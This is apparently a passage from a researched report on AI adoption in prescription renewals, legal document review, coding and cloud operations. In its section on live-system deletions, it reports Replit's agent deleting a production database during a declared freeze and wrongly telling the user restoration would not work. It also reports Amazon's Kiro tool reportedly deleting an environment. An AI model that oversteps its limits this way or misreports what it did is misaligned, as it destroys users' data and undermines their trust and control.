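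Doctors also renew prescriptions in error, but nobody has a comparable figure for them, so it is hard to say whether 1% or 2% would be better or worse than what patients get now.

Unlike a fixed number of early reviews, random audits in phase three would continue after the AI or its patients change. They would also cover renewals that the AI was confident about, just as a random sample of set-aside alerts can reveal attacks that a triage tool missed.

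If the AI sends 2,000 renewals a month and gets ten wrong (0.5%), an audit of 5%, or 100 renewals, would have a 39% chance of including at least one error. An audit of 10% would have a 63% chance. If every renewal audited over a year were correct, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 0.25% with 5% audits (1,200 renewals) or 0.13% with 10% audits (2,400 renewals).

These audits would find errors only after patients had the drug, so they would protect future patients more than current ones. They would also be far more informative if the auditor could see each patient's full medical record, including lab results the AI lacked. For high-risk drugs such as blood thinners, the state could ask for a larger sample or keep human approval permanently.

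### What doctors and lawyers object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor should check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. They said patients who keep renewing without this check may stay on outdated treatment for years.

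The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main answer was that a physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one. That was true, but the board objected to renewals without a physician, which the pilot was meant to lead to. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians acknowledged the current review but objected to any plan for an AI to approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

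The strongest medical objection is that Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed but doesn't contain blood tests or doctors' notes. In a JAMA Internal Medicine critique quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

In its May memorandum, the state's AI office conceded much of this. It wrote that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that Doctronic serves patients with such illnesses. It still decided against requiring access to records, partly because ordinary renewals often happen without that access. Covering doctors approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on dispensing history alone. The office also noted that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule would shut out many of the people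 the service might help most. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and that the company record why patients decline.

The comparison with existing practice is fair up to a point, but the office weakened its own case for leaving records optional. It argued that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. In the same memorandum, however, it asked Doctronic to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and to require laboratory values on file for four other listed drugs, the diuretic chlorthalidone and three that prevent clots.

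Legal scholars worry about who is responsible for a mistake. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes a commentary by Michelle Mello, who noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability and that the state had planned no independent evaluation. She also pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and automatic renewal would remove that prompt.

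Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. The state's AI office proposed deleting the clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and lifting a cap on damages for claims over renewals, set at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues reported that the terms still capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied any physician–patient relationship.

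The state has since added independent checks. It began its own review of the company's results with ten volunteer clinicians and formed a joint working group with the licensing board. In October it announced outside evaluators and new pilots in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

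The case for the pilot rests on patients who go without their medicines. The state cites estimates that not taking prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. An AI that made some errors could still save lives on balance if it reached enough of these patients. But about three months into the pilot, the state wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measures of benefit for later phases.

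Doctronic's own pre-launch evidence doesn't help much either. In a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But urgent care mostly involves choosing a treatment for a new complaint, which the Utah system isn't allowed to do, and the study doesn't test whether an old prescription is still right.

Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company extends an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs and, eventually, new prescriptions for low-risk conditions. Utah already lets an AI issue a patient's first prescription for acne, but a doctor must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

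## Litigation: document review before legal judgment

American lawyers have used machine learning to sort documents for well over a decade, while clinics have had AI scribes for only a few years. Court rulings on the practice show what judges have allowed the software to do, and when.

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a stage called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. Document review means going through the documents a company has collected, mostly emails, to decide which it must hand over. Grossman and Cormack, in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, call a document "responsive" if it meets the criteria for the review, which the opponent typically sets out in a request. Lawyers also hold back privileged documents, such as confidential advice to their client.

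### Why document review came first

Review was expensive because there were so many documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), five women accused an advertising group of sex discrimination. The group's public relations subsidiary, MSL, had about three million electronic documents to search, and its lawyers estimated that review and production would cost $5 per document. At that price, reviewing them all by hand would have cost about $15 million.

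The task also suited machine learning because each document needs only a yes or a no, lawyers' decisions supply the training examples, and a random sample can show how often the software is wrong. Most legal work, such as making a closing argument, has none of these features.

The human standard was also low, and law firms usually gave review to their most junior staff. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, collected earlier measurements of agreement between professional reviewers. Of the documents that at least one reviewer in a pair called responsive, both reviewers did so for only 16% to 35%. Practical Law (2016) reports that software-assisted review consistently beat manual review on recall and precision in tests at the Text REtrieval Conference, a long-running series of search evaluations.

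### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review (TAR) replaces most of the reading with a model that learns from lawyers' decisions. The plan in *Da Silva Moore* had five steps:

1. Senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 documents as relevant or not, then added others from keyword searches, including about 4,000 from the plaintiffs' own keywords.
2. The software learned from these labels and gave every document a score from 100 (most likely relevant) down to zero.
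3. In each of seven further rounds, the lawyers would label at least 500 more documents to see whether the software was still turning up new relevant ones.
4. The lawyers would review and hand over the documents at the top of the ranking, down to a cut-off.
5. They would then read 2,399 random documents from those the software had rejected, to check for anything important.

MSL wanted to stop at the top 40,000 documents regardless of the scores. Peck called that a "pig in a poke" and said the cut-off would depend on the statistics.

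Judge Andrew Peck's opinion of 24 February 2012 was the first in which a court approved technology-assisted review. Both sides had accepted the method in principle and were disputing the details, so he did not impose it. The plaintiffs had already filed objections to his rulings when he wrote the opinion. Grossman and Cormack list later decisions adopting the method in Ireland in 2015 and in England and Australia in 2016.

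Many teams now use a version without a separate training phase, called continuous active learning. The software keeps giving reviewers the documents it scores highest and updates its scores based on their decisions. The review stops when relevant documents become rare. By then, people have read nearly everything that goes to the other side but none of the remaining documents. Since at least 2012, software has alone determined which documents lawyers never see. Security teams that use a model to rank alerts have the same problem with the lowest-ranked ones.

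### The elusion test

Lawyers use an elusion test, a review of a random sample of the unread documents, to estimate how many relevant ones they missed. Suppose a company collects 1,000,000 documents. Reviewers read 200,000 of them, find 45,000 relevant ones and stop. They then read 2,000 random documents from the remaining 800,000 and find 12 relevant ones.

Twelve in 2,000 is 0.6%, and 0.6% of 800,000 is 4,800 missed documents. Recall is the number found divided by the total found and missed, so it is 45,000 ÷ 49,800, or about 90%.

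By chance, the sample could have contained a few more or fewer relevant documents. With 12 in 2,000, the true rate in the unread pile could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.31% to 1.05%. That range corresponds to 2,500 to 8,400 missed documents and recall of 84% to 95%. Smaller samples give wider ranges. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* gives the example of a sample of 1,078 with three relevant documents, for which recall could be from 83% to 99%.

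The elusion rate alone is a poor guide to recall. If the reviewers in the example had found only 5,000 relevant documents and the sample had still contained 12 relevant ones, the elusion rate would still be 0.6%, but recall would be about 51%.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers judged every document correctly. Suppose that 10% of the 45,000 documents they accepted were irrelevant, and that 5% of the 155,000 they rejected were relevant. They would then have found 40,500 relevant documents, wrongly rejected 7,750 and left 4,800 unread, for a recall of about 76%. An elusion test can't reveal the 7,750 because it samples only unread documents.

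ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* makes the same argument with a more extreme example, where recall falls from 76% to 37%. It also cites a 2024 comparison on real documents by Grossman, Cormack and others. In five instances the elusion-based estimate was 16 to 36 percentage points too high, and in the worst it was 91% where fuller sampling gave 55%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs, who gain from stricter tests, but judges have agreed with him in at least two large cases. In April 2025 the judge in a group of lawsuits over insulin prices refused to let a defendant rely on an elusion sample alone and ordered it to sample from all the documents that had gone through the software.

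### Language models against earlier methods

A language model can review documents without training labels. A lawyer writes instructions describing what counts as responsive, and the model applies them to each document. In the most discussed test of this approach, the American law firm Redgrave compared two products from the software company Relativity on 45,004 public documents from the opioid litigation. One was aiR for Review, which uses a language model, and the other was an active-learning tool that selected documents for 24 reviewers to read. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and marked 73 as responsive.

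| | aiR for Review | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% range) | 87.7% (77.9%–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3%–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% range) | 28.6% (22.8%–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4%–48.4%) |
| Responsive documents missed, of the expert's 73 | 9 | 26 |
| Human time | about 18 hours | about 1,123 hours |

*Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website by Keeling, one of the study's leaders, presents the language model as both faster and more complete. The 18 hours don't include time for lawyers to read what the model flagged. The published rates imply that it flagged about 10,000 documents, which would take lawyers another 250 hours to read at 40 an hour. That would still be less than a quarter of the reviewers' time.

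Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data, which Redgrave gave them, and objected that the comparison was uneven. A document counted as found by active learning only if the software selected it and a reviewer also accepted it. For aiR, the model's word was enough. When they applied the same rule to both, most of the difference disappeared:

| Recall, measured against the expert | aiR for Review | Active learning |
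|---|---|---|
| A reviewer must also accept the document | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software's selection is final | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the active-learning tool had put 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, about three-quarters, in front of reviewers. A set that large is bound to include nearly everything relevant, and Cormack and Grossman concede that reviewing it would probably cost too much. They make a better comparison with an older machine-learning method, which learned from 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions and roughly matched aiR. They developed that method, so they have a stake in the outcome too. Still, they show that much of the 24-reviewer team's poor score came from the reviewers' judgments. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert called responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers had accepted.

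Recall had been 100% by the reviewers' own elusion test, because none of the documents sampled from the unread pile was responsive. The test did not detect the responsive documents that had been missed, because they were among those that people had read and rejected.

The expert's judgments also changed. After the blind review, Redgrave showed him the model's reasoning for 151 documents that the model had flagged and he had rejected. He changed ten to responsive and, Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR*, moved six more to borderline. By his revised judgment, the blind review had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents. No second expert checked whether the model's reasoning was correct or only persuasive, and nobody showed him arguments against the documents he had accepted. Cameron says automation bias may explain the changes.

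This was a single legal matter with heavy press coverage, and Redgrave has kept its instructions to the model confidential. Vendors report better numbers from their own work. Syllo, for example, claims an average estimated recall of 97.8% and precision of 79.7% over ten completed reviews, but the documents and the people judging them were different, so the figures can't be used to rank the products.

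eDiscovery Today's *More Accurate (Gen)AI* (2026) describes a cost model in which better precision pays off most in collections with many responsive documents. If 20% of 100,000 documents are responsive and recall is 90%, raising precision from 50% to 80% cuts the number of documents to read from 36,000 to 22,500. If only 5% are responsive, the number falls from 9,000 to 5,625, and a cheaper tool with worse precision may cost less overall.

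### When the software makes the final decision

As of January 2026, no court had declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are responsive, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). A federal court in California accepted the practice on 1 July, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) describes it as the first such federal decision. Peck approved TAR as a judge in 2012 and now writes for the law firm DLA Piper.

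LinkedIn had told the plaintiffs that aiR would make the final decisions, with no training set, and that people would check samples from each category. The plaintiffs objected to LinkedIn's use of 25 keyword searches to narrow the collection beforehand, not to the AI. They also asked for error rates, elusion estimates and the number of people checking. The court ruled against them on all points. It treated aiR as a form of technology-assisted review (TAR) and held that a party must show a specific deficiency before it can demand such figures.

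That rule is awkward for the plaintiffs, because error rates are the most direct evidence of a deficiency. They can still look for other signs, such as an email that mentions an attachment nobody produced. The keyword searches also affect overall recall, because the recall rates of the searches and the software multiply. In the ACEDS article's example, searches that keep 50% of the relevant documents, followed by software that finds 70% of those, give an overall recall of 35%.

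English courts have said less. In *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, Berger knows of one judgment on generative AI in document review, which the Competition Appeal Tribunal gave in 2025. The tribunal allowed such tools where people apply stringent tests and checks.

The first American ruling on software that ranks documents for lawyers came fourteen years before the first on a language model that makes the final choice. That order fits the claim that AI adoption reaches analysis before action. The gap is weaker evidence of what lawyers wanted, since *Schulte* came within a few years of the first capable language models, and the court saw little difference between the two kinds of tool.

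### What lawyers use AI for

Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys’ AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports a rise from 30% to 62% in two years. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) gives a higher figure. Today's Wills and Probate's *AI now ‘firmly mainstream’ and used by 94% of lawyers* gives the highest of the three, from a survey by LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools. The lowest figure comes from the Texas bar, which has no AI product to sell.

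The surveys agree more on tasks. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) covers lawyers alongside accountants and risk staff, and LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports on a survey by the software company 8am.

| Task | Thomson Reuters (legal staff who use generative AI) | LexisNexis (543 legal professionals) | 8am (AI tools made for lawyers) |
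|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 80% | 69% | 58% |
| Document review | 74% | 53% | not listed |
| Summarizing documents | 73% | 62% | 47% |
| Drafting | 59% (briefs and memos) | 53% | 49% |

All of these tasks are analysis, but the lists contain no options such as filing a motion or accepting a settlement, so they could not have shown AI taking such actions. Thomson Reuters asked a more useful question, about agentic AI, and found that only 15% of organizations across all the professions it surveyed use it, compared with 40% that use generative AI. One American law firm attorney told the company that agentic AI "removes oversight a step too far".

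Document review is also the only one of these tasks that lawyers have a settled way to measure. Cameron points out that nobody has an answer key for a summary or a chronology. Legal research is easier to test. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which research tools that look up real legal sources still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time.

### Fabricated citations

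A lawyer who relies on a wrong research answer may pass it on to a judge. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) treats the case as the start of a wave that has since produced more than 2,000 decisions worldwide.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI invented, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gave the total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, warns that the database does not track every fake citation. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee runs a separate tracker, and Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases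 & Fake Citations Tracker*, reported reaching 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

The numbers fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, and he told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as he finds more decisions. Nobody knows how many filings contained unchallenged AI-written text, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate.

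Most of the people on the list had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted the American entries on 12 October and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. ChatGPT is the tool that decisions name most often, but 30 to 40 entries involve products sold to lawyers.

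Penalties are usually small. The median payment in the lawyer cases that list one is $3,000, the largest is $110,204, and courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases. Courts tend to punish concealment more harshly than the error. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologized. Other judges have removed lawyers from a case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that one judge barred a California attorney from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

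A person had signed each of the lawyers' filings, so in principle AI prepared them and a human approved them, which is the arrangement security teams prefer for isolating a machine. But human approval gave little protection because hundreds of lawyers did not check whether the cases existed, even though looking up a case takes a few minutes, far less than rechecking a document review.

### Whose name is on the filing

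Under Rule 11 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool wrote it. Rule 26(g) requires lawyers to make a reasonable check before giving documents to the other side, and Cameron argues that they can't meet this requirement with a number the software reports about its own work. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, managing lawyers must also set clear policies on generative AI. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

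A lawyer who signs someone else's work is still responsible for it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three attorneys broke conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility, and the judge fined only the other two, $3,000 each.

The rules don't ban AI from any of this work, but they make it risky to let a system act without human review. Akron Legal News reports a survey in which 96% of respondents said they would use AI more if accountability for errors were clearer. Some courts have added duties aimed at AI. One state now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library, while a federal appeals court considered a certification rule and declined to adopt one.

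Arbitrus.ai is a private service whose AI judge issues binding decisions for people who agree to opt out of the ordinary courts, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026). The AI makes the legal judgment itself, which goes well beyond sorting documents. Its authority comes from the parties' consent, and if the loser refuses to pay, the winner would still have to ask a court to enforce the decision.

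## Software: writing code and running live systems

Software companies are the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI reaches support functions before core operations. Writing code is how they make their product, and AI took over much of that work in about five years. No rule requires programmers to sign their code, as lawyers must sign court filings and doctors must sign notes. Keeping the software running for customers is also core work, but the same companies have been far slower to let AI act without approval there.

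### From finishing a line to finishing a task

Early coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which programmers began using in 2021, suggested how to complete the line or short function being typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. A coding agent instead takes a description of a whole task, finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and corrects what fails.

When the startup Cognition built its agent, Devin, in early 2024, the basic mechanics of an agent "barely held together", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had become the first Claude model that Silas Alberti, who leads Cognition's research, would trust to run overnight. Both companies profit from such stories, but outside tests support them. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models had about a 50% chance of completing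 checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

McKenna (2024) reported in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* that AI's share of Google's code had passed a quarter in October 2024. Computer Weekly quotes the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as saying that agents wrote about 50% of the code at the end of 2025 and that Google's engineers then reviewed it. In 2026 the share reached 75% of new code, again with human review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Snap has reported a 65% share. Meta set a 2026 target for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they submit.

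Each company decides what to count, and a line an engineer accepted from a completion tool may count the same as one in a change an agent wrote from start to finish. The trend at Google is therefore better evidence than a comparison between companies.

The shares also don't measure how much more code engineers have to review. Suppose a company's AI share rises from 25% to 75%. If its engineers still write as much by hand as before, the total amount of code to review has tripled. If the total hasn't changed, they write two-thirds less by hand and review the same amount. Google is probably somewhere in between. In either case, a smaller share of the changes comes from a colleague who can explain them.

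Google's figures are strong evidence against the claim about which functions adopt AI first, but much weaker evidence against the claim that organizations use AI for analysis before action. Google says its engineers review AI-written code, so a change is still a draft until a person approves it.

### Why code suited agents

Suppose an online shop charges a cent too much tax on some orders. An agent receives the complaint and copies the shop's code into a branch, a separate version that customers never use. It writes a test that reproduces the wrong total, changes the rounding and runs the shop's 3,000 existing tests. Two fail within minutes because the new rounding breaks refunds, so the agent revises its change until every test passes.

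It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. An engineer reads the 30 changed lines and accepts them. The company first releases the new version to 1% of customers, and it can go back to the old one if complaints rise.

The agent took dozens of steps alone, but a mistake in any of them would have wasted only a few minutes of computing. The tests also replaced most of the checking a person would otherwise do. Security analysts and radiologists seldom learn so quickly whether they were right. Quick, automatic test results also help AI developers, who can let a model attempt a programming task many times and train it on the attempts that pass.

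Going back to the old version does not undo every effect of the new one. If the new version had already overcharged 200 customers, the shop would still have to refund them. A branch protects only the code, so an agent with direct access to the shop's customer database could do lasting damage before anyone reviewed its code.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the work

A code change can pass every test and still be unacceptable, because tests check only what someone thought to test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR experiments in which models that scored high on older benchmarks often wrote changes that a project's maintainers, the people who decide what enters its code, would not have accepted.

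Cognition, where Lu and colleagues work, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Other changes are scored on how many of the criteria they meet, with more weight on the important ones.

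The graders run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. The tests must fail there, because a test that passes cannot detect the fault. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. The graders use a language model to assess readability and style.

In one task, a maintainer asked for a program to print all its warnings through a single function. Claude Opus 4.8, the top scorer at the time, used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had therefore made this a reason to reject the code.

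In June 2026 Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition released a stricter version in October, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in the previous version. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
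| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

All six models scored within eight points of each other on the older version, but the newer version's larger tasks and stricter standards widened the gap to 22 points. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

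The score can be lower than the share of changes a maintainer would merge, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes therefore clear every blocker, and at most 54.5% have a fault serious enough to stop a merge.

These results are consistent with Google's 75%. Google's engineers choose which tasks to give an agent and can send back a poor change, while FrontierCode's maintainers aimed to write hard tasks and gave the models no second chance after review. A company could therefore reasonably merge small, routine changes without review, though the scores are a reason to review large ones.

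Cognition also has an interest in the results, since it sells a coding agent. It plans to keep the original tasks private so they stay out of training data, which means outsiders cannot check the grading. Lu and colleagues gave no score for human contributors, whose changes maintainers often reject too.

### How AI entered the handling of outages

After a release, an operations team keeps the software running. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides outage handling into four stages. The team notices a problem (detection), judges how serious it is and assigns it to the right engineers (triage), finds the cause (diagnosis), and makes the change that restores service (mitigation).

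Engineers first used language models in this work for advice. According to Tran and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues made the first attempt, training versions of GPT-3 on Microsoft's private incident reports. From a description of a new incident, the models suggested a likely cause and a remedy, and engineers decided what to do with the suggestions. Other researchers trained models to read incident tickets and route them to the right team.

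Cloud companies marketed their early tools in a similar way. Google Cloud said the investigations feature of its assistant, Gemini Cloud Assist, collects errors and recurring patterns from a customer's logs, ranks them, and uses them to identify probable causes and make recommendations.

The early research is hard to verify because its data were private. Tran and colleagues built a public test from the reports that five cloud services publish after outages. Engineers write these reports after they know the cause and the remedy, so the researchers had to remove sentences that revealed either one before using the reports to test a model.

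### How often AI finds the right cause

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis methods on 90 recorded faults from eight public datasets. Each method received the same data, including performance measurements, logs and records of which program called which, and had to name the faulty component. The researchers counted how often its first answer was right. A random guess would be right 5.5% of the time.

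They compared specialized agents, which follow an investigation procedure that researchers designed in advance, with simple set-ups that leave the model to decide what to examine. These results are averages over mid-priced models:

| Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent | 77% |
| A model that writes its own database queries | 73% |
| A single question to a model, with selected evidence | 65% |
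| Best specialized agent | 53% |
| Best statistical method | 39% |
| Weakest specialized agent | 16% |

Accuracy was higher with stronger models. Codex was right in about 87% of cases with either GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the most capable Claude models, so the best available accuracy may be higher.

One case shows why fixed procedures failed. In a simulated shop, the "cart" program queries the "inventory" program to check whether a product is in stock. The routing rule for these requests matched none of the running copies of inventory, so the system refused every request. Cart reported hundreds of errors, while inventory reported none and stopped receiving requests.

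One specialized agent followed a procedure that had no step for reading logs and wrongly identified cart as the faulty component. Another traced the chain of failing requests and also stopped at cart. The statistical methods looked for measurements that rose sharply, but inventory's had fallen. The simple set-ups found the log lines showing that cart could not reach inventory, and they correctly identified inventory as the faulty component.

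Naming the right component is not enough to repair it, however. Restarting inventory would have achieved nothing, because the routing rule would still have matched none of its copies. The test scored only the name of the component, so a score of 87% does not show how often an agent would choose the right fix. Accuracy also fell when the fault was in something more specific. On the mid-priced models, Codex was right for 81% of faults in a whole service but 64% of those in a single machine.

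Real outages are probably harder than the ones in the test, because operations teams also have to handle some kinds of cases that the researchers excluded. The researchers screened 542 cases and excluded 194, including some with several faults at once and some whose data held no evidence of the fault.

The answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Bi and colleagues ran two of the simple set-ups three times each. With GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, 32% to 36% of cases were right in some runs and wrong in others, compared with 7% to 8% for the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Longer reasoning raised accuracy by only a few points.

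A model may also reach a correct answer with too little evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 simulated faults. The best result was 78% on one test system and 68% on the other. In 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on the other, GPT-5, now an old model, named the right cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. An engineer approving a fix in those cases would need to repeat much of the investigation or trust the model.

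Diagnosis is fast, though. One set-up took 45 seconds per case and was right 85.6% of the time. If a company with 40 outages a month let an agent this accurate act on its first answer, the agent would start from the wrong component about six times. If an engineer had to approve each fix instead, most of the delay at three in the morning would come from waking the engineer.

### Two deletions in live systems

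In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a product with the AI agent of Replit, whose service both writes and runs software. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted a live company database. Tom's Hardware reported that he had declared a freeze on changes beforehand. The agent told him that restoring the earlier version would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reported.

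Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged in a post that NDTV reproduced that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which holds live data. He wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically. Masad also announced better ways to restore earlier versions and a planning-only mode for the agent, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

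Replit lacked the protections that make coding agents fairly safe. The agent's mistakes in development could reach live data because the two were not separate. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since nothing stopped the agent from deleting the database during it. The deletion could be undone, but Lemkin nearly missed this because he was relying on the agent to tell him.

The other case involves Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon disputes much of the press account. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes in mid-December. The Standard, summarizing that report, wrote that the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a system customers used was down for 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused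 by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, saying someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions). It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. In March it rejected reports that AI-written code had caused several outages on its shopping site, saying that only one of those incidents had involved AI tools and that the cause was unrelated to AI.

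Amazon's and the newspaper's explanations of the December outage can both be right. The role gave the tool more power than it should have had, and a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage. Amazon's statement does not, however, address whether the tool chose to delete the environment. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to fix a test system, but it causes an outage when customers depend on the system.

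Amazon says it added safeguards afterwards, including mandatory peer review for production access. An engineer there may therefore use an AI tool to write code, but needs a colleague's approval before accessing a live system.

### What operations agents may change

Operations teams have let scripts act on live systems since long before language models, restarting crashed programs and adding servers at busy times. As Microsoft points out, a script runs the same action whatever the context. Companies have been slower to let an agent choose the action.

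The three largest cloud providers now offer agents that investigate problems on their customers' systems. When a customer first sets one up, it cannot change a live system without a person's involvement:

| Agent | What it can do at first | What it takes to change a live system |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | Read only | An administrator grants write access, and the customer's settings determine whether each change needs approval |
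| Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent | Read only | The customer turns on changes, and a person approves every one |
| Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, working in the background | Read logs and performance data | An administrator grants it further access |
| Gemini Cloud Assist, in a chat | See whatever its user can see | The user consents to each change |

Google Cloud also keeps its background agent out of databases and file storage unless an administrator specifically allows access.

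The Microsoft and AWS agents will not delete anything, whatever access they have. Microsoft's agent blocks every delete and remove command and leaves deletions to the user. It also blocks commands to the service that stores passwords and keys. The AWS agent will not delete anything even when the customer's settings permit it and a person has approved it. These rules would have prevented either agent from carrying out the deletions at Replit and AWS, but they do not cover coding tools such as Kiro.

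Takayama (2026), a writer for the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, tested the AWS agent in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. Takayama broke a test system by removing the rule that allowed traffic to reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan, but it could not carry it out because adding such a rule was not on Amazon's list of supported actions. In another test, the network was missing a route. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the system recovered.

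When a person approves an action by the AWS agent, Amazon gives the agent temporary credentials that work only for that action, so the agent can't use that approval to do anything else.

These default settings support the claim that organizations use AI for analysis before action. The evidence is clearer than in imaging or prescribing, where the law limited what AI could do, because no similar licensing rule required Microsoft, Amazon or Google to make their agents read first. But vendors choose defaults for cautious customers, some of whom will change them, so the settings are weaker evidence than what customers do.

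### The loosening of approval in 2026

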